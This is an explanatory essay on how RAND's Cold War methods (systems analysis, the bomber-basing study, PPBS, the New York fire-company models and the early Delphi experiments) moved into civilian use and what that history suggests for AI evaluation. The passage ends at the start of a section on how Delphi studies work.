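# How secret Cold War forecasting and analysis methods shaped civilian technology assessment, and what that suggests for AI evaluation

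## Secret research in the Cold War and the idea of technology assessment

During the Cold War, the United States military paid civilian researchers to study problems, above all nuclear war, on which there was almost no experience to draw. The researchers therefore developed general methods for comparing options and reasoning about the future. Systems analysis compares the cost and effectiveness of whole alternative ways to reach a goal. The Delphi method turns specialists' judgments into group estimates through repeated anonymous questionnaires. Other such methods include war games, written scenarios and fault trees (diagrams that break a system failure into smaller failures). Much of the work was classified. From the 1960s onward, the methods spread into city government, company planning, nuclear regulation and advice to Congress. This history is topical again because in 2026 the United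 States set up classified testing of its most capable AI models.

### From operations research to RAND

This history begins with operations research, which uses scientific and mathematical methods to get better results from existing forces and equipment. For example, an analyst would take the ships and weapons as fixed and ask how large a convoy should be. British scientists started this work early in the Second World War. In June 1940 the United States set up a committee under the engineer Vannevar Bush to coordinate military science, and several of its members travelled to England to see the British groups' work. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *A History of the Department of Defense Federally Funded Research and Development* (1995), the Americans then applied the approach to fighting German submarines. By the end of the war the Navy's group had about 80 scientists and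 spent $800,000 a year.

When the war ended, most scientists wanted to return to their universities. The Navy persuaded the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to sponsor a much smaller version of its group. The Army Air Forces, which became the separate US Air Force in 1947, had larger plans. Their commander, General Henry "Hap" Arnold, wanted scientists to plan years ahead of any particular weapon. At a conference on 1 October 1945, his planners discussed the obstacles. Civil service pay would not attract the best people, scientists would be reluctant to work directly under officers, and a university would probably refuse a highly classified project. An existing company could at least start the work, and Arnold was close to Donald Douglas, the head of Douglas Aircraft in California, whose daughter had married Arnold's son.

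On 2 March 1946 Douglas received a $10 million contract to study intercontinental warfare and recommend "preferred techniques and instrumentalities" for it. The work was named Project RAND, from "research and development". Its first report, a design study for an artificial satellite, appeared that May. Within two years the project had about 200 staff, including mathematicians, engineers, economists and psychologists.

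Rival aircraft makers distrusted a research group inside Douglas, and Douglas came to believe that the Air Force was denying it contracts to look fair. In May 1948 RAND separated from Douglas and became an independent non-profit corporation. The Ford Foundation gave it an interest-free loan and guaranteed a bank loan, which together supplied $1 million in operating capital, according to the Philanthropy Roundtable. The Air Force transferred its contract to the new corporation in November and remained its main funder until 1962.

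RAND was unusually free for an organisation with one dominant customer, as it could start its own studies and turn down Air Force requests. *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962* (Hounshell, 1997) recounts that Congress pressed the Air Force to cut back on consultants in the early 1960s. RAND's president, Frank Collbohm, answered that the only alternative to giving RAND what it wanted was to close it. The official who had gone to negotiate a compromise reported that he had accepted the old terms "with a gun at our head". RAND's independence from its sponsor was real, but it did not amount to scrutiny by outsiders, most of whom could not read the classified studies.

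### How classification worked

American officials mark classified documents Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how much damage disclosure could do to national security. To read them, a person needs a clearance, which the government grants if it decides after a background investigation that it can trust that person with material at a given level. Even with the right clearance, the person must have a "need to know", which means somebody has judged that their work requires that particular information.

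Secrecy could keep even a project's advocates from knowing that it existed. Two RAND researchers, Amrom Katz and Merton Davies, spent years urging the Air Force to photograph the Soviet Union from space. After the Soviet Union launched its Sputnik satellites in 1957, the government put a satellite project of this kind under the Central Intelligence Agency and publicly claimed to have cancelled it. According to Invention & Technology's *How Rand Invented The Postwar World*, the government also kept the truth from Katz and Davies, because Katz talked about satellites so much that his sudden silence would have aroused suspicion.

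Secrecy also divided people who worked in the same building. RAND's Nuclear Physics Department got most of its money from the Atomic Energy Commission, which guarded nuclear secrets under tighter rules, and the department ended up cut off from the rest of RAND. American Heritage mentions a basement room for war games that required its own special clearance. The mathematician Richard Bellman had serious trouble keeping his clearance in the 1950s, and some colleagues shunned him during that time. In a 2011 article on RAND, reviewed by Hixson (2011), the historian Janet Farrell Brodie argues that secrecy on this scale had no precedent and that the founders built it into RAND's structure from the start. Hixson notes the irony that RAND also inspired the era's most famous breach of secrecy, the leak of the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War.

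Agencies can release a "sanitised" version of a classified document by cutting out the sensitive passages. In February 1954, RAND's Bruno Augenstein wrote a Top Secret report on long-range missiles armed with nuclear warheads. The public could read it, with deletions, from April 1974.

In secret research, three different things about a study can be hidden to different degrees, and hiding each one causes different problems.

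When a method is secret, only insiders can find the errors in its reasoning. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig, an adviser to the Air Force and consultant to RAND, devised the simplex method for problems such as finding the cheapest mix of supplies that meets a set of requirements. If costs and requirements are all linear (twice the amount costs twice as much), the permissible mixes form a many-sided solid, and if there is a best mix, at least one corner of the solid achieves it. The simplex method starts at one corner and moves to a neighbouring corner that is no worse, repeating until no neighbour offers an improvement. Hounshell reports that Dantzig's paper on the method stayed classified until 1951.

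A forecast can apply an openly understood method to secret data. Any engineer could have followed Augenstein's 1954 argument, for example. Missiles were too inaccurate to be much use with ordinary atomic bombs, but a far more powerful bomb makes a wide miss tolerable, and a lighter bomb is easier to launch. Augenstein had information, which outsiders lacked, that the coming hydrogen bomb would be more powerful and more compact than people had expected. Without those figures, a reader could accept every step of the argument but couldn't tell whether the conclusion was right.

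A result can also be secret even when the reasoning behind it is ordinary. RAND's study of where to base American bombers found that a surprise attack could catch them on the ground, a finding that would have been useful to Soviet planners. Outsiders may be able to repeat such an analysis, but they cannot tell what the government concluded from its own analysis or whether it acted on the conclusion.

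Officials did not always classify with such distinctions in mind. In the 1950s the RAND economist Burton Klein and his colleagues concluded that the Pentagon was trying to plan weapons research in too much detail. They gave the Air Force two classified briefings on this. The essence of both appeared under Klein's name in *Fortune* in May 1958, so in this case the secrecy seems to have applied more to the briefings than to the ideas in them.

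Most of the methods in this history were published within about a decade. The simplex method took a few years, and the 1951 experiment that started Delphi took eleven. Dantzig wrote more than seventy research memoranda and papers at RAND, and almost fifty of them appeared in open journals. Bellman wrote around 250 papers, most of which also appeared in open journals. Many applications of the methods stayed secret for much longer. RAND kept a separate two-volume index of its secret publications and classified the index too. In 1957 Herman Kahn, the RAND physicist who later wrote the best-selling *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), directed a study of civil defence that was still classified when Hounshell wrote in 1997.

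### A research centre between government and industry

RAND became the model for a type of institution that the government has called a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) since 1967. RAND itself is a corporation that runs several FFRDCs, the oldest of which is its Air Force division. An FFRDC gets long-term funding and access to secret government files and companies' confidential data. In return, it gives up profit, manufacturing, commercial clients and the right to compete for federal work, so that nobody can suspect it of steering decisions toward its own products.

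Secrecy was one reason for the arrangement. A centre could read sensitive intelligence and then write a specification for industry that did not reveal it, so fewer companies needed to see the secret. Secrecy also had drawbacks, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. Need-to-know rules sometimes kept information from studies that could have used it. Universities grew uncomfortable with classified work on their premises, and the centres gradually moved toward becoming independent corporations. For decades, the parties decided case by case whether anyone outside the sponsoring agency could see a study's results.

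The Pentagon has sponsored more than 70 such centres over the years. The number peaked at 43 in 1972 and had fallen to ten by 1995. Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, counts 41 still operating across the government. Of these, 26 are laboratories, 10 study policy and strategy as RAND's do, and 5 help agencies design and test complex systems. The centres spent $31.8 billion on research and development in the 2025 fiscal year, according to NCSES's *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*.

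### Technology assessment and foresight

Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely effects, done to inform public decisions. An assessment of a supersonic airliner would cover who will have to live with the noise as well as whether the aircraft will fly. It differs from ordinary evaluation because it takes place before the decision. When Congress had its own Office of Technology Assessment, from 1972 to 1995, a sister agency, the General Accounting Office, mainly evaluated programmes already under way, as The Black Vault's *OTA Reports, 1993* (2015) explains.

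Foresight is a looser word for organised thinking by a government or company about possible futures, and it need not involve prediction. A firm that imagines three oil markets and asks how it would cope with each is doing foresight, even if it has no view on which will occur.

Writers on the subject often confuse the terms for statements about the future. In *Experts, Social Scientists, and Techniques of Prognosis in Cold War America*, Dayé (2020) usefully distinguishes three kinds. A prediction, in his sense, comes without evidence, and people believe it because of who made it. A forecast rests on evidence that a specialist has assessed, though it still involves judgment. A "prospection" makes no firm claim about what will happen, but identifies the factors that matter and explores how they might interact. Events can show that a forecast was wrong, but they can hardly refute a prospection,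 so it has to be judged by whether it improves someone's decisions.

Civilian assessors, like the nuclear planners, had to give advice before the evidence existed. This partly explains why military methods appealed to them.

### Three routes out

People took some of the methods with them when they changed jobs. Charles Hitch, head of RAND's economics department, became the Pentagon's comptroller in 1961 under Robert McNamara, the new Secretary of Defense. McNamara hired several more RAND researchers, and others went to universities.

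This work also reached the public in print, either because the authors published it openly or because an agency declassified it later. Hitch and his colleague Roland McKean had set out their approach in a 1960 textbook that anyone could buy. Declassification was much less dependable. RAND's satellite studies of the early 1950s became public only in the mid-1990s, when they mattered mostly to historians.

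Governments also brought military methods into civilian work by order or by contract. In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson ordered civilian agencies to adopt the Pentagon's budgeting system. According to a grant summary on Grantome for the historian David Jardini's research, RAND's trustees voted on 14 July 1966 to end the corporation's exclusively military focus. Contracts for work on social problems followed. RAND's *Our History* lists a joint institute with New York City in 1969 and a decade-long study of housing programmes. It also describes how RAND modelled the water flows that a hydrogen bomb exploding off the East Coast would cause, and later adapted those models to help the Netherlands build a storm-surge barrier.

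The route by which a method reached civilian users probably affected what they learned. An analyst who changes jobs brings habits and unwritten know-how, including a sense of where the method fails. A textbook reader gets the procedure without most of that knowledge, but has the chance to criticise it. An agency ordered to use a method may be unable to judge it. Hounshell warns that the Cold War assumptions in RAND's work were by no means apparent to the universities and agencies that adopted it, a warning that applies to all three routes.

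### What historians argue, and four questions

Historians disagree about how far military funding changed the research it paid for. Paul Forman argued in 1987 that it changed the content of American physics as well as its institutions. Daniel Kevles and Roger Geiger, reviewing a later book with a similar argument, replied that nobody had shown what "natural" course the science would otherwise have taken.

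Four historians matter most on the methods themselves. Jennifer Light, in *From Warfare to Welfare* (2003), argues that defence experts looking for new work recast the troubles of American cities as problems their tools could solve, often with disappointing results. Jenny Andersson's *The Future of the World* (2018) presents research on the future as a political struggle between people who wanted to manage the future and people who wanted to open it to choice. Rebecca Slayton, in *Arguments that Count* (2013), argues that experts need an established way of putting their case in numbers before officials will listen, and that this explains why physicists' objections to missile defence carried weight long before those of software specialists. Dayé writes about trust. Frightened decision-makers asked experts how to know the future, and the experts recommended asking experts. He says this circularity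 went virtually unnoticed at the time.

These arguments suggest four questions to put to every case:

1. What exactly was secret: the method, the data or the result?
2. Who was able to check the work?
3. How accurate or useful did it prove?
4. What changed when the method became civilian?

A Pentagon panel, the Teapot Committee, reviewed Augenstein's missile report. It heard RAND's findings in 1953 and soon afterwards made recommendations that mirrored RAND's, according to a RAND volume marking fifty years of work for the Air Force. The Air Force began its ballistic missile programme in 1955. The panel's chairman, the mathematician John von Neumann, was as well qualified as anyone to judge the work, but he had also advised RAND since its earliest days. Few people had both the skill and the clearance to check such a report, and RAND recruited its advisers from among them.

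## Systems analysis: from bomber bases to federal budgets and fire stations

In its early years RAND mainly used systems analysis, in which analysts could question the bombers, the bases and even the goal. According to Invention & Technology, the RAND researcher Edwin Paxson used the term to mean the study of a military operation together with all the activities around it. Paxson led RAND's first large systems analysis, which went so badly that RAND changed how it used the method.

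### Paxson's bomber study

Paxson studied how the Air Force could best bomb the Soviet Union. He compared more than 400,000 combinations of bombers and bombs to find the one that would do the most damage per dollar in a single strike. RAND finished the study, which Hounshell calls a debacle, in the tense days after Americans learned in 1949 that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. It favored a huge fleet of cheap, mass-produced bombers much like those of the Second World War. Air Force officers, nearly all of them pilots, had wanted a far more advanced aircraft, and they hated the study.

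Two of Paxson's assumptions probably pushed the answer towards cheap aircraft, though the pilots' dislike proves nothing. He assumed the war would end after one strike, so his calculation gave no credit for a bomber that came home and could fly again. He also ignored how little the United States had of the uranium and plutonium that atomic bombs need. When bombs are scarce, it can be worth paying for a better aircraft to get each one to its target.

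RAND's researchers called the underlying difficulty the "specification problem". Before analysts can optimise anything, somebody has to decide what to maximise or minimise, which was very hard to do for a nuclear war. RAND's next large study, on air defence, didn't solve the problem either. RAND then gave up on a general theory of air warfare and turned to narrower questions where it expected large benefits.

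### The bomber base study, step by step

One such question was where to base the bombers. By RAND's account, the work began in the summer of 1951, when Air Force headquarters staff asked for it, and sped up in 1952 at the request of General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff. Albert Wohlstetter, a logician by training, led the team. RAND completed the first phase in 1953 and briefed it widely within the Air Force. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954), a long classified report numbered R-266, contains the full account.

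A systems analysis starts with an objective. The team wanted the bases that would give the bomber force of 1956 to 1961 the greatest striking power. Nobody can calculate striking power directly, so they estimated how much it would cost to destroy 80% of a set of Soviet industrial targets while Soviet bombers were attacking the American bombers. They also fixed the budget and calculated how many targets the force could destroy.

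The next step is to set out the alternatives. The team began from the Air Force's earlier plan for 1956, which called for about 1,600 B-47 medium jet bombers (including a reconnaissance version). These could reach a target 1,750 nautical miles away and return without refuelling. Most would stay in the United States in peacetime. Because even the closest American bases were about 3,300 nautical miles from the Soviet industrial heartland, nearly all the bombers ready for combat would move overseas when war broke out and spend several days on bases there before their first strike. The team compared four broad ways of operating the force.

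| Basing system | What the bombers would do in wartime | How it came out |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced overseas bases | Move to bases near the Soviet Union and fly from there | Middling cost against a small Soviet attack, but very high cost against a large one |
| Intermediate overseas bases | Move to overseas bases farther back | Worst of all, with expensive long flights and bombers still exposed on the ground |
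| Air refuelling | Stay at US bases and refuel from tanker aircraft in flight | Safer on the ground, but very expensive |
| Ground refuelling | Stay at US bases and land briefly overseas to refuel | Cheapest, and little affected by the size of the Soviet attack |

The team compared these systems using a model built around four distances: from each base to its targets, to the best places to enter Soviet air defences, to its American supplies, and to the places where Soviet bombers could start an attack on it. A base near the target is cheap to fly from but easy to attack. Studying any one distance alone would have missed this conflict, so the team estimated the combined effect of all four on costs and losses.

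Costs depended on how the bombers refuelled. In air refuelling, each extra tanker adds less distance than the one before. With tankers, a B-47 force able to reach 3,600 nautical miles cost three times as much as one limited to the aircraft's ordinary 1,750. Reaching 4,200 nautical miles cost five times as much, and reaching 5,200 cost ten times as much. A refuelling base on the ground added only about 15% to the three-year cost of a wing of B-47s, excluding the base's defences and expected damage. In one comparison of summer campaigns against Soviet industry, the air-refuelled force cost 3.2 times as much as the ground-refuelled one.

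The team measured effectiveness by the number of bombers that would survive to attack. They estimated that a single mass strike with 120 bombs could destroy or badly damage 75% to 85% of the medium bombers if it caught them on their American bases without adequate warning. With enough warning for crews to fly the aircraft away, the loss would fall below 20%. Bombers overseas would rarely have time to escape, because about five-sixths of the planned overseas bases were within 100 miles of the sea, where radar coverage was poor. Even at home, the Air Force had parked its aircraft close together to save on construction, and had generally put buildings near the best aiming point for an attack on the aircraft.

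The choice of what to count made a large difference in the analysis of overseas bases. A package of extra defences cut the cost of each bomber that survived to fight by 35%, but it looks like waste if one counts only the cost of each bomber the Air Force bought, which rose by 30%.

The last step is to test whether the answer holds under different assumptions. The team tried a Soviet attack with 30 bombs and 200 bombers, and another with 120 bombs and 400 bombers. Advanced overseas bases cost less than air refuelling against the smaller attack but not against the larger one, while ground refuelling was barely affected by the larger attack. The team also made some assumptions that favoured the rival systems. For example, they assumed that bombers on overseas bases would fly twice as many missions as bombers at home, and they left out the aircraft that would probably be lost in complicated air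 refuellings. Ground refuelling still came out ahead. This kind of argument is useful when nobody knows the true figures, because a reader who thinks the assumptions are too generous to the rival systems has even more reason to accept the conclusion.

So the team recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using overseas bases for refuelling. A bomber would then be on the ground near the Soviet border for only two or three hours, at times an enemy would find hard to predict. The team also wanted radar warnings to trigger evacuation automatically, with a threshold low enough to send the bombers off two or three times a year. RAND's *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design*, an outline for a paper on method, argues more generally that systems analysis is "best conceived as constructive, not judicial", meaning that analysts should design options that hold up under many assumptions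 as well as rank the ones they receive.

### How good was the base study?

Wohlstetter and colleagues were fairly open about the limits of their work. Most of their campaign calculations used only industrial targets, even though overseas bases had an advantage against targets such as moving armies and supplies. They wrote that no one reliably knew what Soviet forces would be able to do in 1956. Overseas bases could look better if the Soviet threat turned out much smaller than expected.

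The team's forecast about missiles held up poorly. The team thought missiles were unlikely to change its conclusions about the cost of distance for the next decade, but the Air Force had intercontinental missiles on alert by the end of 1959. Bruno Augenstein had argued for such missiles in a RAND report two months before the base study appeared. He also belonged to a separate RAND team that confirmed the finding about bombers on American bases, so the missile work and the base work were connected.

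That separate team was one check on the study. Officers from the Air Staff and the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bomber force, also helped. All of them had clearances, so no outsider tested the figures on bases, radar and Soviet bombs.

Hounshell thinks the bomber-basing study was perhaps RAND's most famous systems study, at least in its effect on Air Force policy before 1962, but he warns that historians have distorted the picture of RAND's work by giving it so much attention. RAND credits the study with helping to turn American strategy towards a secure "second-strike" force, one that can survive an attack and retaliate. It is hard to say how much of that change the study caused, because the Air Force had already adopted refuelling bases for some of its medium bombers. No war tested the study's predicted losses. Still, the case for warning and evacuation was strong, because these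 measures cost little compared with the bombers they might save.

### From RAND to the Pentagon

The economist Alain Enthoven joined RAND in 1956, and by 1959 he was frustrated that its studies seemed to be filed away rather than acted on. In *Oral History Transcript*, Enthoven (1968) recalled raising this with his superior, Charles Hitch, who suggested that he spend a year in the Pentagon and see the problem for himself. Enthoven started there in May 1960. When Hitch became McNamara's comptroller the next year, he phoned Enthoven almost immediately and asked him to help reform the Defense Department's management.

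Hitch's reform was the Planning-Programming-Budgeting System, or PPBS. Until then, the Army, Navy and Air Force had each prepared a budget, divided mostly by what the money would buy, such as personnel or equipment. Under PPBS, officials grouped spending by purpose. Air Force bombers and the Navy's missile submarines, for example, went into the same programme because both were meant to deter or fight a nuclear war. This made it natural to compare how much each did for the money. Enthoven explains in *How Systems Analysis, Cost-Effectiveness Analysis, or Benefit-Cost Analysis First Became Influential* (2019) that a five-year programme tied strategies to forces and forces to budgets, while his systems analysts helped McNamara choose among weapons.

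The base study clearly influenced how McNamara made such choices. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cost/Effectiveness* describes him comparing bombers and missiles by the warheads they could deliver, accuracy, ability to get through defences and "combat effectiveness per dollar of outlay". He also wanted to know how many would survive if the enemy struck first.

By 1965 Enthoven was an assistant secretary reporting directly to McNamara. President Lyndon Johnson had domestic reasons to like this work. Enthoven recalled that at a White House meeting in 1966, Johnson told Pentagon officials that the money they saved could go to social programmes. Johnson gave the example of a project that had trained unemployed young men as underwater welders.

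### PPBS in the civilian agencies

On 25 August 1965 Johnson announced that he was asking federal agencies to introduce a "very new and very revolutionary system" of planning, programming and budgeting. The Bureau of the Budget sent instructions in October. Henry Rowen, who had written the base study with three others, had by then moved to the bureau and helped introduce the system. *How Systems Analysis, Cost-Effectiveness Analysis, or Benefit-Cost Analysis First Became Influential* gives 1966 as the year in which Johnson directed all departments to set up offices modelled on Enthoven's.

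Each agency had to sort its activities into programmes by purpose, regardless of which office ran them. Its officials had to compare the main options within each programme and defend a recommendation in "program memoranda", and tabulate expected results and costs for several years ahead in a "program and financial plan". They also had to carry out special studies of difficult questions. At the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, for example, analysts compared how much seat-belt campaigns and cancer screening would cost per death averted.

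*Implementation and Use of PPB in Sixteen Federal Agencies* (1969), by Edwin Harper, Fred Kramer and Andrew Rouse, found that most of the agencies still planned and budgeted much as they had before, and that the system did better where the head of an agency wanted analysis and used it. In June 1971 the Office of Management and Budget, the bureau's successor, told agencies that they no longer had to submit the memoranda, multi-year plans and special studies with their budgets. That ended PPBS as a general requirement for civilian agencies, although the Pentagon kept its own version.

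In *A Death in the Bureaucracy* (1973), the political scientist Allen Schick blamed Johnson's administration for imposing PPBS everywhere at once, with little preparation, too few good analysts and too little data. Budget staff carried on with their usual routines, and the new analysts who worked beside them had little influence on the numbers.

Aaron Wildavsky, another political scientist, thought better preparation would not have helped. An agency needs to know how its activities combine to produce results before it can budget by programme, and for most social problems nobody knew. Staff therefore produced a lot of paperwork that their superiors could not use. In *Rescuing Policy Analysis from PPBS* (1969), Wildavsky proposed that small groups of analysts instead study a few important questions for officials with the power to act on the answers.

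James Schlesinger, a RAND economist who later became Secretary of Defense, put more weight on politics. In *Systems Analysis and the Political Process* (1967), he pointed out that politicians build coalitions among people who want different things and often want them soon. A vague goal can hold such a coalition together, and an analyst who insists on stating the goal exactly may break the coalition up. Schlesinger thought analysis could still sharpen a debate, but he doubted that it could settle one.

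Low compliance fits all of these explanations, so the surveys give little basis for choosing between them. The Pentagon's better experience doesn't help much either. The Pentagon had trained analysts and a determined secretary, which supports Schick, but it also had a clearer chain of command and more agreement about its purpose, which supports Schlesinger. If anything, what happened next supports Wildavsky somewhat.

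Defenders of PPBS could point to analysis that outlasted its paperwork, though what survived looks more like the selective analysis that Wildavsky wanted than a system for the whole federal budget. Several departments kept their policy analysis offices. In 1981 President Ronald Reagan ordered agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations, and later presidents kept a form of that review. Rowen, who became RAND's president in 1967, led the creation of its graduate school for policy analysts in 1970. Alice Rivlin, who had run the health department's planning office, gave a measured defence in *Systematic Thinking for Social Action* (1971). She thought analysts had learned a good deal about who suffered from social problems and who gained from public programmes, but much less about which services worked best.

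### Fire companies in New York

New York City gave RAND's analysts a smaller civilian problem and a client, the Fire Department, that wanted an answer. John Lindsay became mayor in 1966, and his budget director wanted a research institution like RAND for the city. When the Ford Foundation did not fund one, he turned to RAND, which was looking for work outside defence. The fire project began in January 1968 and lasted until the joint New York City-RAND Institute closed in September 1975. *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science* (Green and Kolesar, 2004) gives the fullest account, and it is an insider's account because Peter Kolesar was a member of the team.

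Between 1963 and 1968, the number of fire alarms in the city rose from 116,000 to 227,000 a year, while firefighting resources stayed almost constant. Some fire companies (crews with a fire engine or ladder truck) went out more than 8,000 times a year, or nearly once an hour. Many people in the department wanted a modern communications system to replace a telegraph network from the days of horse-drawn engines. The analysts, most of whom at first came from RAND's military work, helped relieve the worst bottlenecks. But they decided the larger problem was how many companies the city needed and where to put them.

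The team went to fires, slept in firehouses and spent months cleaning up punch-card records that nobody had analysed. They also built a computer simulation of the department's operations, because testing new arrangements on real fires would have been dangerous. They wrote several sophisticated mathematical models, but the simple ones proved more useful.

The most useful idea came out of a conversation. Kolesar had spent many days in a room papered with maps of fires and firehouses, and wondered aloud why there was no general law of fire protection. Edward Blum, the project's leader, answered immediately that distance falls with the square root of the number of companies, because distance is the square root of area. It took months to develop and test this. Kolesar and Blum published the result in 1973 in *Square Root Laws for Fire Engine Response Distances*, with support from theory, simulations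 and measurements. It can be written as:

average travel distance ≈ c√(A/(N − b))

Here A is the area of a district, N is the number of companies stationed there and b is the average number busy at other fires. The idea is that the N − b free companies share the district, so each covers an area of A/(N − b). A square of that area has sides of length √(A/(N − b)), and a typical trip is a fraction c of that length. The constant c depends on the street plan and on how the companies are spread out. For companies scattered at random, c is 0.5 if engines can drive in straight lines and about 0.63 if they must follow a rectangular grid.

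If no companies are busy (b = 0) and the city removes 20% of them, the average trip distance is multiplied by 1/√0.8, an increase of only about 12%. This part of the rule is attractive to a city short of money.

Removing companies increases the average distance more when many of the others are busy. If a district has 20 companies, 8 of them busy, and loses 4, the number free falls from 12 to 8, and the average distance rises by a factor of √(12/8), or about 22%. The average number of busy companies, b, is the alarm rate multiplied by the total company time each alarm takes up. RAND's *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Company Travel Times* uses both as inputs. Because b is an average, the formula underestimates the distance on a night when the number of busy companies varies widely, since the busy hours add more to the average distance than the quiet hours take away.

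Time matters at a fire, but nobody in the department knew how fast its engines travelled, so the analysts sent out stopwatches. The firefighters' union resisted at first, and some of the watches hit firehouse walls or fell off trucks without explanation. The team still collected enough data to fit the model in *Determining the Relation between Fire Engine Travel Times and Travel Distances*. On a short trip, an engine speeds up for half the way and slows down for the other half, so the time is 2√(D/a), where D is the distance and a is the acceleration. On a longer trip, it also cruises at a steady speed v, and the time is v/a + D/v. A short trip therefore takes only about 6% more time when the distance is 12% longer.

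The team also found that traffic and the hour of day had only minor effects on average speed. This may be surprising for New York, and the lost stopwatches are a reason for some caution.

### Which companies to close

Where a city should cut fire companies depends on its goal as well as on the square-root rule. In an invented example, two districts are the same size. The busy one has 16 companies, 10 of which are usually out, and the quiet one has 4, all usually free. Removing one company lengthens the average trip about twice as much in the quiet district as in the busy one. If the city wants travel distances to be as equal as possible, it should cut in the busy district, where trips would still be shorter after the cut. But the busy district probably has far more than twice as many fires, so if the city wants the shortest average trip over all fires, it should cut in the quiet district.

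An analyst who ignored companies already at fires would get a more lopsided answer. With b = 0 in both districts, losing a company appears to add nine times as much distance in the quiet district as in the busy one. So the same formula can favour either neighbourhood, depending on the goal and on how well the user accounts for busy companies. Kenneth Rider, a member of the team, later published a model that let fire chiefs choose their own balance between a low average time for the city and equal times across districts.

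In 1972 the city closed six companies and permanently moved seven others. The team estimated the project's benefits at $5 million a year, against a department budget of $375 million. The project cost about $500,000 a year, less than running one company. As the city's finances collapsed, the mayor's office asked for more closures, and the analysts used their models to look for the ones that would do the least harm. By 1978 the city had closed 24 company locations and disbanded 10 of the companies.

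### Did the closures make the fires worse?

During the 1970s, fires destroyed large parts of the South Bronx and other poor neighbourhoods. Rodrick and Deborah Wallace argued, first in the journal *Management Science* in 1980 and later in a book, that the fire station closures helped to cause this. In their view, the city cut protection where buildings were old, crowded and already burning often. Fires then spread further, residents and landlords left, and the empty buildings burned too. Joe Flood makes a similar charge in his book *The Fires*. *Pencil Pushers the Culprit in New York Fires* (Halbur, 2010) summarises the charge that RAND suggested cuts to save money, and that these cuts led to a season of deadly fires in the poorest areas.

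Members of the RAND team answered the Wallaces in the same journal in 1980. Green and Kolesar later wrote that the pressure for closures came from the mayor's office, which demanded cuts, and not from the models. They added that other considerations, some openly political, also shaped the decisions. The team had proposed putting more companies on duty in the evening, when alarms peaked, and fewer at quiet times, but the firefighters' union defeated every version. The team also designed a program to suggest where to move idle companies when a neighbourhood's own were all out. At the height of the fires, dispatchers used it many times a day.

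The timing partly supports the modellers. Alarms had nearly doubled by 1968, four years before the first of these closures, so the closures cannot have started the rise in fires, though they could have made it worse. Researchers could test this by comparing neighbourhoods that lost companies with similar ones that kept them. That is difficult because the city did not choose the neighbourhoods at random, and those it chose might have had more or fewer fires than the others even without the closures.

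A weaker point in the modellers' case is their use of response time as a measure of safety. The fire officers' union, UFOA, a party to the dispute, quotes a 1975 article in which the RAND team presumed that faster responses would save lives and property "even though the magnitude of the effects is unknown". RAND's *Fire Severity and Response Distance* did provide some evidence, reporting that in wooden and other non-fireproof buildings, the proportion of fires already serious when companies arrived typically rose by about 5% for each extra mile. If the average trip is half a mile, making it 12% longer adds only 0.06 miles, which by this estimate would raise the proportion of serious fires by about 0.3%. That would be a small effect on an ordinary night. The estimate is much less informative about a night when all the nearest companies are at other fires, which is the case the critics care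 about most.

Analysts at RAND's New York institute also built a model for the city's police to allocate patrol cars, which more than 40 police departments eventually received. It assumed that each call needed one car, though over 30% of calls in New York brought more than one. Users could roughly correct for this while there were plenty of cars. After the city cut its patrol force in the late 1970s, the police found that the model seriously underestimated delays, even with the correction. Green and Kolesar later supplied a better model. This case shows how a model that works for a well-staffed service can become misleading after cuts it was used to plan. It does not show that the fire models, which were different, failed in the same way.

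On balance, the claim that a RAND formula burned down the Bronx goes well beyond the evidence. It is plausible that the closures made some fires worse, and the team relied on average travel times, which were a poor way to rule that out.

Critics could at least argue about this in public, because the team published about 15 papers in refereed journals and RAND released its reports. In the 1950s, hardly anyone outside the government could have challenged the base study. But the two sides were still unequal. The firefighters' union and the affected neighbourhoods sued to stop the closures and lost, partly because of the strength of the city's analysis.

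## The Delphi method: from bombing estimates to technology forecasts

The bomber base study depended partly on figures that nobody could measure, such as how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would have in 1956. Analysts usually filled such gaps by asking a knowledgeable colleague or calling a meeting. In RAND's Mathematics Division, Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey looked for a better way. Their Delphi method added feedback to anonymous questionnaires by giving the experts a summary of what the group said between rounds.

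### The bombing experiment of 1951

Helmer had been interested in the reliability of forecasters for some years. In *An Experiment in Estimation* (1947, listed by RAND under his full surname, Helmer-Hirschberg), he proposed to measure how well the available people could predict, and whether larger groups or extra information improved their predictions. RAND researchers also tried combining the tips of horse-racing experts, which they could check within a day.

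The experiment that started Delphi had no such check. In 1951 Dalkey and Helmer asked seven experts to take the view of a Soviet planner and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cripple American munitions production. According to Borchers in *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, four were economists, and the others were a systems analyst, an electronics engineer and a specialist in how well physical targets withstand bombing. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs. After further rounds of questionnaires, the range narrowed to between 167 and 360 (367 in another passage of the article).

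That is a striking change, but no such attack took place, so nobody can say whether the final range was closer to the truth than the first. Dayé also separates the experts' final estimates from a "corrected" set, so the experimenters' own adjustments may account for some of the agreement. Dalkey later valued the exercise instead for bringing out a rough model of strategic bombing, which grew into a detailed one.

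The original report was top secret for about ten years. In 1962 RAND issued *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts*, which it describes as an "unrestricted abridgement and revision". Dalkey and Helmer (1963) published an article under the same title in *Management Science*. The 1962 version included the bomb estimates, which by then were mostly of historical interest because both sides had hydrogen bombs.

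The method, data and result all stayed secret for a decade, but the general argument for relying on experts did not. In 1959 Helmer and the philosopher Nicholas Rescher published *On the Epistemology of the Inexact Sciences*, which defended the use of expert judgment in fields without well-tested laws. Outsiders could read this argument three years before they could read about the experiment, and in that time they had no way to know that the experiment had not tested accuracy.

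### How a Delphi study works

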